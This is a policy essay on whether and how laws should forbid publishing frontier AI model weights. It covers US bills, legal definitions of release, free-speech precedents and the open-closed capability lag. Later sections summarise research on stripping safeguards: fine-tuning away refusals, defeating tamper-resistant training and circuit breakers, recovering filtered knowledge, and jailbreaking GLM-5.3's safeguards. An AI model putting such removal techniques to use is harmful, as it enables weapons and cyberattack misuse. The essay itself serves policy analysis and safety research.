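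California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have prohibited developers from making a covered model available for commercial, public, or foreseeably public use if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The prohibition applied to both API access and downloads. The bill also required developers to be able to fully shut down the copies of their models that they controlled, so this requirement did not rule out publishing weights.

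California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Its definition of "deploy", which Counsel Stack reproduces, begins with making a frontier model available to a third party for use or modification. That covers both customers who send requests to the model and customers who receive its weights. The law treats unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so that part of the definition excludes a leak that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

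A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, comes closer to the definition a non-release mandate needs. It lists open-weights release, open-source release, hosted inference and on-device distribution as separate "distribution modes", so a regulator could attach different duties to each. However, a contract customer's private copy of a model does not clearly fit any of the four.

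### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from late 2026 that would have the Commerce Department regulate frontier AI in the United States. Each proposal would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What happens before deployment | Power to block | Status on 4 December 2026 |
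|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer publishes a risk report | Emergency orders | July version in House committees; Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval | Refusal of approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model against binding standards | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | Discussion draft, not yet introduced |

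The July version of the FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties. They introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI draft comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy.

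The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", a definition taken almost word for word from SB 53. Publishing weights clearly qualifies, and so does selling API access.

The bill distinguishes releasing weights from selling API access in another definition, that of a substantial modification. This is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the bill gives "releasing a model weight" as an example. Suppose a developer sells API access to a model in October and publishes the weights in November, as Moonshot did. If the bill applied, the developer would have to publish a second report by the day it released the weights, but it would not need permission to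 release them.

The bill does not define "releasing", and it defines a "model weight" as a single numerical parameter. Read literally, the example covers the release of even one number out of trillions. The condition that the change must require a new risk assessment prevents the most absurd results, but the text would be better if it referred to enough of the weights to run the model.

According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Because "deployment" includes making a model available for copying, the Secretary could stop a developer from publishing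 weights. An order issued after publication could take down the official download page, but it would not bind most of the people who already had the weights, because the power covers only developers.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A public download is the clearest kind of release, so the requirement would presumably cover it. The harder case is a developer that gets approval for API access and later wants to publish the weights. Unless publishing the weights needs its own approval, officials will have judged the model with its server-side safeguards in place, and users will receive it without them.

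The SAFE AI draft could end open-weight releases of the most capable models, depending on how officials write the government's safety standards. If the standards required a developer to monitor users or patch faults, no downloadable model could meet them. If they depended only on how dangerous a model is with its safeguards removed, weaker models could still pass. Critics who say the draft would end open-weight models therefore have a reasonable worry about the standards, but they exaggerate if they mean that it outlaws open weights as such. Neither Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a ban on publishing weights.

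Liability could discourage the publication of weights without forbidding it. Hashim and colleagues attribute a liability regime to only one of the three proposals, the SAFE AI draft, which would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a criminal downloads a model and tells it to attack a hospital, the attack is hardly an unintended action of the model. But if a downloaded agent breaks into a company while doing an ordinary task, the victim might sue the developer, which had no way to monitor or stop that copy. Insurers would presumably charge more to cover a model whose developer had published the weights. The July FRONTIER text relies on fines for breaking its rules, and Trahan's summary lists no section that would let victims claim compensation.

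Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from July, comes closer to a non-release mandate, though it doesn't use that term. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. If that requirement covers every copy, publishing the weights of such a system would be illegal. If it covers only the copies a developer controls, as in SB 1047, publication would remain legal and the switch would not affect downloaded copies.

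### Testing three definitions

A law could define release as making the weights publicly available, giving up control over a copy, or transferring any usable copy to someone outside the developer. Here, a developer controls a copy if it can stop the copy from running, and a copy is usable if the recipient can run it. The table applies these definitions to the eight cases.

| Case | Public availability | Loss of control | Any transfer of a usable copy |
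|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Release | Release | Release |
| Gated download | Unclear; depends on who can qualify | Release | Release |
| Customer's own servers | Not a release | Release, unless the developer can disable the copy | Release |
| Encrypted weights on a device | Not a release | Not a release while the developer can disable the model | Release |
| Partner cloud | Not a release | Not a release if the partner must obey a shutdown order | Release |
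| Government testers | Not a release | Release | Release |
| Careless leak | Release once the public can find the file | Release | Unclear; "transfer" may imply a deliberate act |
| Derivative | Depends on a separate rule | Depends on a separate rule | Depends on a separate rule |

A law could define release as making the weights publicly available. This definition matches everyday usage and would not restrict ordinary business dealings. But it would not cover a developer that sells unprotected copies to 500 companies, any of which could leak the weights or use them without safeguards. Developers could also avoid it by adding a nominal restriction, such as a form that approves everyone who fills it in.

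The any-transfer definition is the hardest to evade and the most disruptive. It would forbid a developer to run its model on a rented cloud if the cloud company could use the copy, even though many customers reach hosted models this way. It would also forbid giving copies to outside testers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal that would require developers to hand over weights on request for evaluation in a federal programme. If Congress passed both that proposal and a ban using this definition, without an exemption, a developer that received such a request could not comply with both laws.

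Defining release as the developer's loss of control over a copy of the weights comes closest to the purpose of an API-only condition, but control comes in degrees. A contract that lets the developer demand deletion gives it some control, but a customer can ignore the demand. The law should therefore require something that inspectors can test, such as the developer's ability to stop any copy within 24 hours even if the person using it refuses to cooperate. A copy on a partner's cloud could pass this test if the law placed the same shutdown duty on the cloud company. A copy that a bank ran on its own hardware would fail unless the hardware needed the developer's permission to keep running the model.

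A law should also bind people who lawfully receive a copy of the weights, whichever definition it uses. The July FRONTIER text places its duties on whoever trained the model. If a developer's customer posted the weights, the customer would usually not be a "frontier developer", so the bill's reporting duties would not apply.

### How large does the model have to be?

Nobody wants to ban the release of every model, so these laws need a threshold. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

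6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 3% of the American threshold and a third of the European one. This kind of threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the amount of computing power before training starts, but it doesn't measure danger. As training methods improve, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model, so a growing number of dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. The July FRONTIER text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Executive Order 14110 tried to define the relevant models by what they could do. That fits the aim better, but a developer can't be sure whether the law covers its model until someone has tested it.

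### When is a derivative the same model?

The definition should cover any altered copy of a model that keeps most of the original's abilities. A fine-tuned copy contains nearly everything in the original, so if publishing one did not count as a release, a developer could change a few weights and post the result. An adapter (the small set of extra numbers that some fine-tuning produces) is different because nobody can run it without the original. If the original is secret, publishing the adapter alone gives away very little.

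A law also has to specify when someone who alters a model becomes its developer. SB 1047 required at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, costing more than $10 million. The European Commission's guidance generally sets the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The July FRONTIER text has no such minimum and adds the computing power of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. If a hobbyist used 10¹⁹ operations to teach a downloaded model trained with 10²⁶ operations to write recipes, the total would be 1.0000001 × 10²⁶. On a literal reading, the hobbyist might have to publish an assessment of the model's catastrophic risks before sharing it.

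Distilled students create the opposite problem, because the law may not cover them. Publishing a student releases none of the teacher's weights, and the computing power used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. If the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the student took 3 × 10²⁴, the student falls far below the threshold even if it has copied the teacher's most dangerous skill.

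It would make more sense for a law to judge a student model by its own abilities than to treat it as a copy of its teacher, because most students acquire only some of the teacher's abilities and many people train models partly on text that other models wrote. A developer would then need permission to publish a student if it met the same tests for danger as the models that the law restricts, whatever its origin.

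### Accidents and theft

A developer can lose control of a copy of its model's weights by publishing them on purpose, leaving them on an open server or having them stolen by a foreign intelligence agency. A law that punished all three equally would be unfair to the victim of theft, and might discourage it from reporting the theft.

For deliberate publication, the authority needs to prove only that the developer knew it was making the weights available. For leaks, the usual legal standard is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, under which someone is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

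Suppose a $2 million security measure would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%, and one leak in ten leads to $1 billion of damage:

0.01 × 0.1 × $1,000 million = $1 million

The measure costs more than it saves, so skipping it is not negligent. If half of all leaks caused that much damage, the measure would save $5 million and skipping it would be negligent. Nobody knows the true proportion for frontier models. A law would be more predictable if it required specific precautions, such as those RAND lists for each security level, and treated failure to take them as negligence.

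SB 1047 listed the "inadvertent release" of weights among the incidents that a developer had to report. The July FRONTIER text would give developers 72 hours to report unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration, and it drops SB 53's condition that somebody be hurt. But if an employee posted the file on a public website by mistake, a lawyer could argue that nobody who downloaded it broke in, so SB 1047's wording is safer. FRONTIER also requires large developers to have a plan for securing weights that aren't public and to follow it, so a careless developer could be fined even if nobody had taken the file.

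### An exemption for testers

Outside experts sometimes need the weights themselves, for instance to find out what a model can do once someone has trained away its refusals. The July FRONTIER text allows for this by excluding from its definition of "deploy" any access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

That exemption is too loose for a non-release mandate. Meta could have argued that it gave LLaMA to approved researchers mainly for evaluation, yet the weights leaked. A developer could also call a limited launch to thousands of companies an evaluation. A safer exemption would name the recipient and the purpose, require security as strict as the developer's own, and set a date for deleting the copy. Many testers would not need the exemption, because Shevlane's remote analysis would let them run experiments without holding a copy.

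### Are weights protected speech?

In the United States, a developer could challenge a non-release mandate under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The best precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting a program on the internet counted as exporting it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. A Ninth Circuit federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 for him in 1999. It held that cryptographers use source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to express scientific ideas. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion without firm deadlines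 or proper court review.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court added that what the code does also matters in deciding how far the government may regulate it.

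Neither case ended in a final ruling against export controls. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, the government relaxed its rules to let people publish encryption source code if they notified officials, and the larger panel never ruled. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

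By analogy, a developer could argue that publishing weights communicates a scientific result. Researchers study open weights to learn how models represent facts and why they make mistakes, and they can't do this as well through an API. A mandate requiring official approval before release would also be a prior restraint, as in Bernstein's case.

However, weights are far more functional than expressive. Programmers can understand the ideas in source code by reading what another programmer wrote, but nobody writes the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody can read them like a program or a musical score. Researchers learn from weights by running them and measuring what happens. The Bernstein panel itself stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive.

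A third case supports this reply. In 2001, the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program that decrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the law targeted what the program did on a computer. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

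A carefully written mandate would have a good chance of passing that test. It would target abilities such as hacking, and developers could still publish papers, training code and the model's answers. The government would have to show that the danger was real and that the mandate would reduce it. A mandate that depended on the opinions a model expressed would face much stricter review and would probably fail.

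American users could raise their own objection if the law stopped them from downloading a foreign model. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. Users would still have to persuade a court that a file of weights is more like a pamphlet than a machine.

A law's procedure matters as well as its definition of release. The emergency orders in the July FRONTIER text avoid many of the faults that the Bernstein panel found. As Congresswoman Lori Trahan summarises them, the orders would need written reasons and would expire, the Secretary would have to justify them at a hearing, and the developer could challenge them in court. An approval system like the MONITOR Act's would be easier to defend if it had a clear standard, a deadline for the decision and a quick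 appeal. The any-transfer definition would be the most vulnerable, because a professor would have to ask for permission to send a copy of the weights to a co-author.

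## What does a regulator gain by forbidding release?

A regulator that forbids a developer from publishing a model's weights mainly gains time. The ban does little for containment once someone beyond its reach publishes a model with the same capabilities. Most of the recent estimates put that delay at two to seven months. Its value depends on how much more harm people would do with the weights than through the API, and on what defenders do in the meantime.

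### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step test for marginal risk and applies it to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for a way in | People alter pictures of acquaintances or celebrities |
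| Existing risk | Attackers already had free automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can take images down |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Many real cases, some using models fine-tuned on one person |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models on their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone |
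| Uncertainty | Assumes that defenders keep better tools than attackers | New safeguards won't affect models already published |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a lot in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies may have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open weights increased it.

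A regulator considering a non-release mandate should compare publication with API access as it works in practice, including resellers who hide their customers and fine-tuning that removes refusals. Kapoor and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. They add that their test does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

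### The NTIA's advice to wait

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied a similar test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation. The last comparison matters most for a ban because a ban affects only future releases.

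In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA considered restricting model weights, promoting openness and monitoring the risks. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be, so it chose monitoring and kept the option of restricting some weights later. It also advised the government to measure how long open models take to match closed ones.

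NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come after its release.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new release raised the risk by 5% compared with the models already available, each increase might look acceptable, but after 20 releases the risk would be about 2.7 times its starting level (1.05²⁰). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends deciding in advance how much total risk is tolerable. Better defences can offset some of the increase.

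### What has changed since 2024

The reassuring result on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, an assumption that is now weaker. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build a complete cyberattack without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published the work.

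Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. The researchers had the model study fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. It worked out the underlying flaws and built working attacks on six recent releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

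*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. The Firefox result suggests that a small criminal group could afford at least the computing power.

Some supporters of open models have reconsidered their position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited the question after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. However, The Next Web reported in October that researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to help find the flaws in that wave that affected the programming language PHP. Those discoveries are evidence that AI has become good at finding weaknesses, but they provide little evidence of how much risk publishing weights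 adds.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the open-weight lag, researchers first combine each model's results on a set of tests into one score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index that Raschka used. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag keeps growing until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323 and was 177 days behind.

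The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a ban because it measures how long that level of ability was available only in closed models. No open-weight model has yet matched Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368.

Regulators may care more about a particular danger than about a model's overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack a simulated company network, a task that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the network it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

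CAISI, a US government body, also tested GLM-5.2 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table compares these estimates with Epoch AI's average for overall ability since January 2026.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | Overall | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
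| Epoch AI | Overall | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's figures point to open models being further behind closed ones in hacking than in general, but CAISI's point to the opposite. The size of the lag can also depend on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months earlier. If they counted back from October, the lag was closer to four or five months when GLM-5.3 came out in August.

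The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare a model for them or the questions can end up in its training data.

Whether the lag is shrinking is also unclear. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows the overall lag rising slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

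### What a delay is worth

A simple formula shows how the lag affects the value of a ban:

harm averted = (monthly harm if released − monthly harm through the API) × months until a comparable model is published beyond the rule's reach

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would do 10 units of harm a month with the published weights and 3 through the API. Forbidding release would then avert 7 units a month, which comes to 21 over a three-month lag and 45.5 over a lag of 6.5 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

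| Change | Calculation | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Copying through the API cuts the lag from 6.5 to 4.5 months | 7 × 4.5 | 31.5 |
| API safeguards work badly, so monthly harm through the API is 8 | 2 × 6.5 | 13 |
| Rivals can't build on the leading lab's weights, which lengthens the lag from 3 to 5 months | 7 × 5 | 35 |
| A comparable model is already public | 7 × 0 | 0 |

The last row describes a real case, in which Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, when the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for 27 days. An American ban on publishing Ergo would have averted almost nothing, unless Ergo has some dangerous skill that Kimi lacks. A ban would also change little at companies such as Anthropic that already keep their best models' weights private. A regulator would gain most from a ban if a developer was ahead of every open-weight rival and about to publish.

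Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, but the defenders plainly made use of the time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that open-weight models had made it pointless to argue about restricting one company's model, which would be true if they caught up almost immediately. In this case the defenders had time because Anthropic chose to withhold the weights, though no law required it to.

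If attackers simply wait for the next open model and then carry out the same attacks, a ban postpones the harm without preventing it.

The formula also works badly for a catastrophe. If each month with the weights public carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible disaster that does 100,000 units of harm, the monthly average rises by 100 units, ten times the ordinary harm. The result then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows. The average also treats a small chance of disaster like a steady series of minor, recoverable losses, although people may not recover from the disaster.

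A short delay removes little of this kind of risk. If the risk of a disaster is 0.1% a month, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 11.3%. If a ban removed the risk completely for the first three months, the chance would still be about 11.0%. The ban would reduce it much further only if defenders used those months for work they could not do later, or if the ban covered every developer.

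### Gains besides delay

API-only access also preserves the developer's logs and gives the authorities a company to hold responsible. Both advantages disappear if an attacker uses a different model whose weights are already public.

Defenders can prepare better if they know which abilities attackers may soon have. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which people with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Mozilla, for example, could use that time to shorten the gap between publishing a security fix and delivering it to Firefox users.

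Waiting also preserves the option to publish later. If tests after six months show that a model is less dangerous than officials feared, the loss is six months of the benefits of release. This is a reason to give a non-release order an expiry date, so that officials have to justify it again with newer evidence.

### What a ban costs

The formula leaves out what people lose when they can't download the weights. If publication would bring 5 units of benefit a month beyond what the API provides, the net gain from a ban with a three-month lag falls from 21 to (7 − 5) × 3 = 6. If the lost benefit is 8 units a month, the ban does more harm than good, and a longer lag increases the net loss.

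Some research requires access to a model's weights. AISI says its Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its work. Other researchers need to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, which they can't do once a company has retired it from its API. Giving approved researchers access to the weights would allow some of this research, but the developer or an official would have to decide whose work qualified.

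Privacy is harder to replace. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone.

A ban also leaves users more dependent on the developer, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Kapoor and colleagues add that when many services depend on one model, they can all fail in the same way. Open weights don't entirely solve this, because thousands of companies may build on the same open model and inherit its flaws.

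Forbidding release also deprives security teams of a model they can adapt to their own systems and use while under attack without depending on an outside provider. Open models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Some benefits of open weights don't count against a ban on releasing frontier models, because they come from small models that a rule with a sensible threshold would exempt. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model on a phone with no signal.

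### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a much lower price, and the Trump administration considered action against Chinese open-weight models. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes one reported option, a ban meant to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve America's lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* adds that officials had weighed sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation.

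Technology companies answered with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic never did. The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and are hard to trace or withdraw, but argued that openness may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe.

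The signatories begin by arguing that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability. This is true, but defenders can get them without publication, as the organisations with early access to Mythos did. The argument is stronger for a small company or a town council that no developer would select for such a programme. But the Firefox experiment found that a published fix helps attackers for a period before it protects users. Whether wide access favours defenders therefore depends partly on how fast they can deliver fixes.

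The signatories also said that open weights let many people find faults and develop safeguards. Outsiders can study an open model more thoroughly, but an attacker can leave out those safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the safety organisation SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Z.ai could have trained it to refuse more, but anyone with the weights could have reversed much of that training.

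The letter's warning about closed models has more support. Its signatories said these models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Outsiders got into Mythos Preview, and the order against Fable 5 cut off customers worldwide. But a breach is a weak argument for publishing, because even if thieves took the weights, they might not share them.

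Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a good objection to a ban on use, but it doesn't apply to a non-release mandate, which would stop a developer from giving attackers the weights. However, an American mandate could not bind the Chinese developer Moonshot.

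Instead, Amodei called for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Stopping distillation could lengthen the lag if copying is an important reason Chinese developers keep up, but it is still uncertain whether it is. The signatories also accepted narrow legal measures against unlawful copying.

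Amodei disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as the most likely exception. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. This difference in speed is a serious concern, but how much a model would help an attacker is uncertain. NTIA pointed out in 2024 that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It found that no model at the time offered more help with such weapons than the internet did, but that finding is too old to settle the question for 2026 models. Amodei wanted tests before release to settle the question.

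Testing before release would deal with NTIA's problem of evidence that arrives too late. However, Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that is safe behind an API but dangerous once someone removes its safeguards. If such a model fails the test for publication, the test has the same effect on it as a non-release mandate. Anthropic can consistently oppose banning open weights as a category and still support a system that keeps the most dangerous models' weights private.

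Critics questioned both sides' motives. David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Forlini found neither side fully convincing, because Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, software companies want cheaper models, and OpenAI may want to keep the government out of its launches. These interests justify checking the claims, but they don't show which are false. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

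Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. There is a little evidence that Chinese developers might cooperate. Staff from Z.ai helped Tse and colleagues write their risk framework, which recommends more cautious danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. The framework is voluntary and came out about three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

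## Can weights be published in a way that keeps some control?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still decide what information the model contains and when to release the weights. If those measures prevent serious harm, a regulator has no good reason to forbid publication, because a ban would deprive people of the benefits of open weights.

### Why trained safeguards come off

A model picks up most of its knowledge in its main training run, from trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests, using far less data. This later training changes the model's answers but leaves most of the knowledge in place, so someone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. A provider can screen for this when customers fine-tune through its API, but not once they have downloaded the weights.

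*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It says that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing safeguards too burdensome.

### Training a model to resist tampering

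Tamper-resistant training is meant to make published weights harder for an attacker to misuse. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that retraining works less well. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject.

Researchers who propose such methods often report that the methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

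Even retraining on harmless text can remove the protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models protected by circuit breaking and retrained them on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the protection quickly stopped working. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many kinds of attack in one test, which makes it harder for a developer to choose only attacks that its model survives.

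### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues had more success by removing material from the training data, so that the model never learned it. They used harmless biology as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Their software searched each document for listed terms and sent any document with at least two of them to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. About 8.4% of the documents in the main training data had at least two listed terms, and the strictest filter removed all of these without using the classifier.

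Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The share should be even smaller for a larger model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing the options side by side, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The team then retrained the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of the kind of science that the filter had removed, over up to 10,000 steps. They resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards.

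That attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, it would cost $136, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good training material might be a bigger one. The harmless dataset they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including its test questions. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble, which would stop an amateur more easily than a state laboratory.

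Filtering does not prevent a model from using knowledge that someone supplies later. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model's help. That is less reassuring for a frontier model, which could find, combine and explain many passages that the person would not understand.

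Partial filtering of training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it published in August 2025. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without the cut. Filtering has also failed in specialised biological models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that common techniques can recover the missing knowledge. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a non-expert who undid one model's filtering in a weekend with an AI coding agent, though GovAI judged the risk from that model to be low because better models were already public.

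### Putting the knowledge in a removable module

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with a good use for it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would roughly double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to get both versions from one training run. The company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic.

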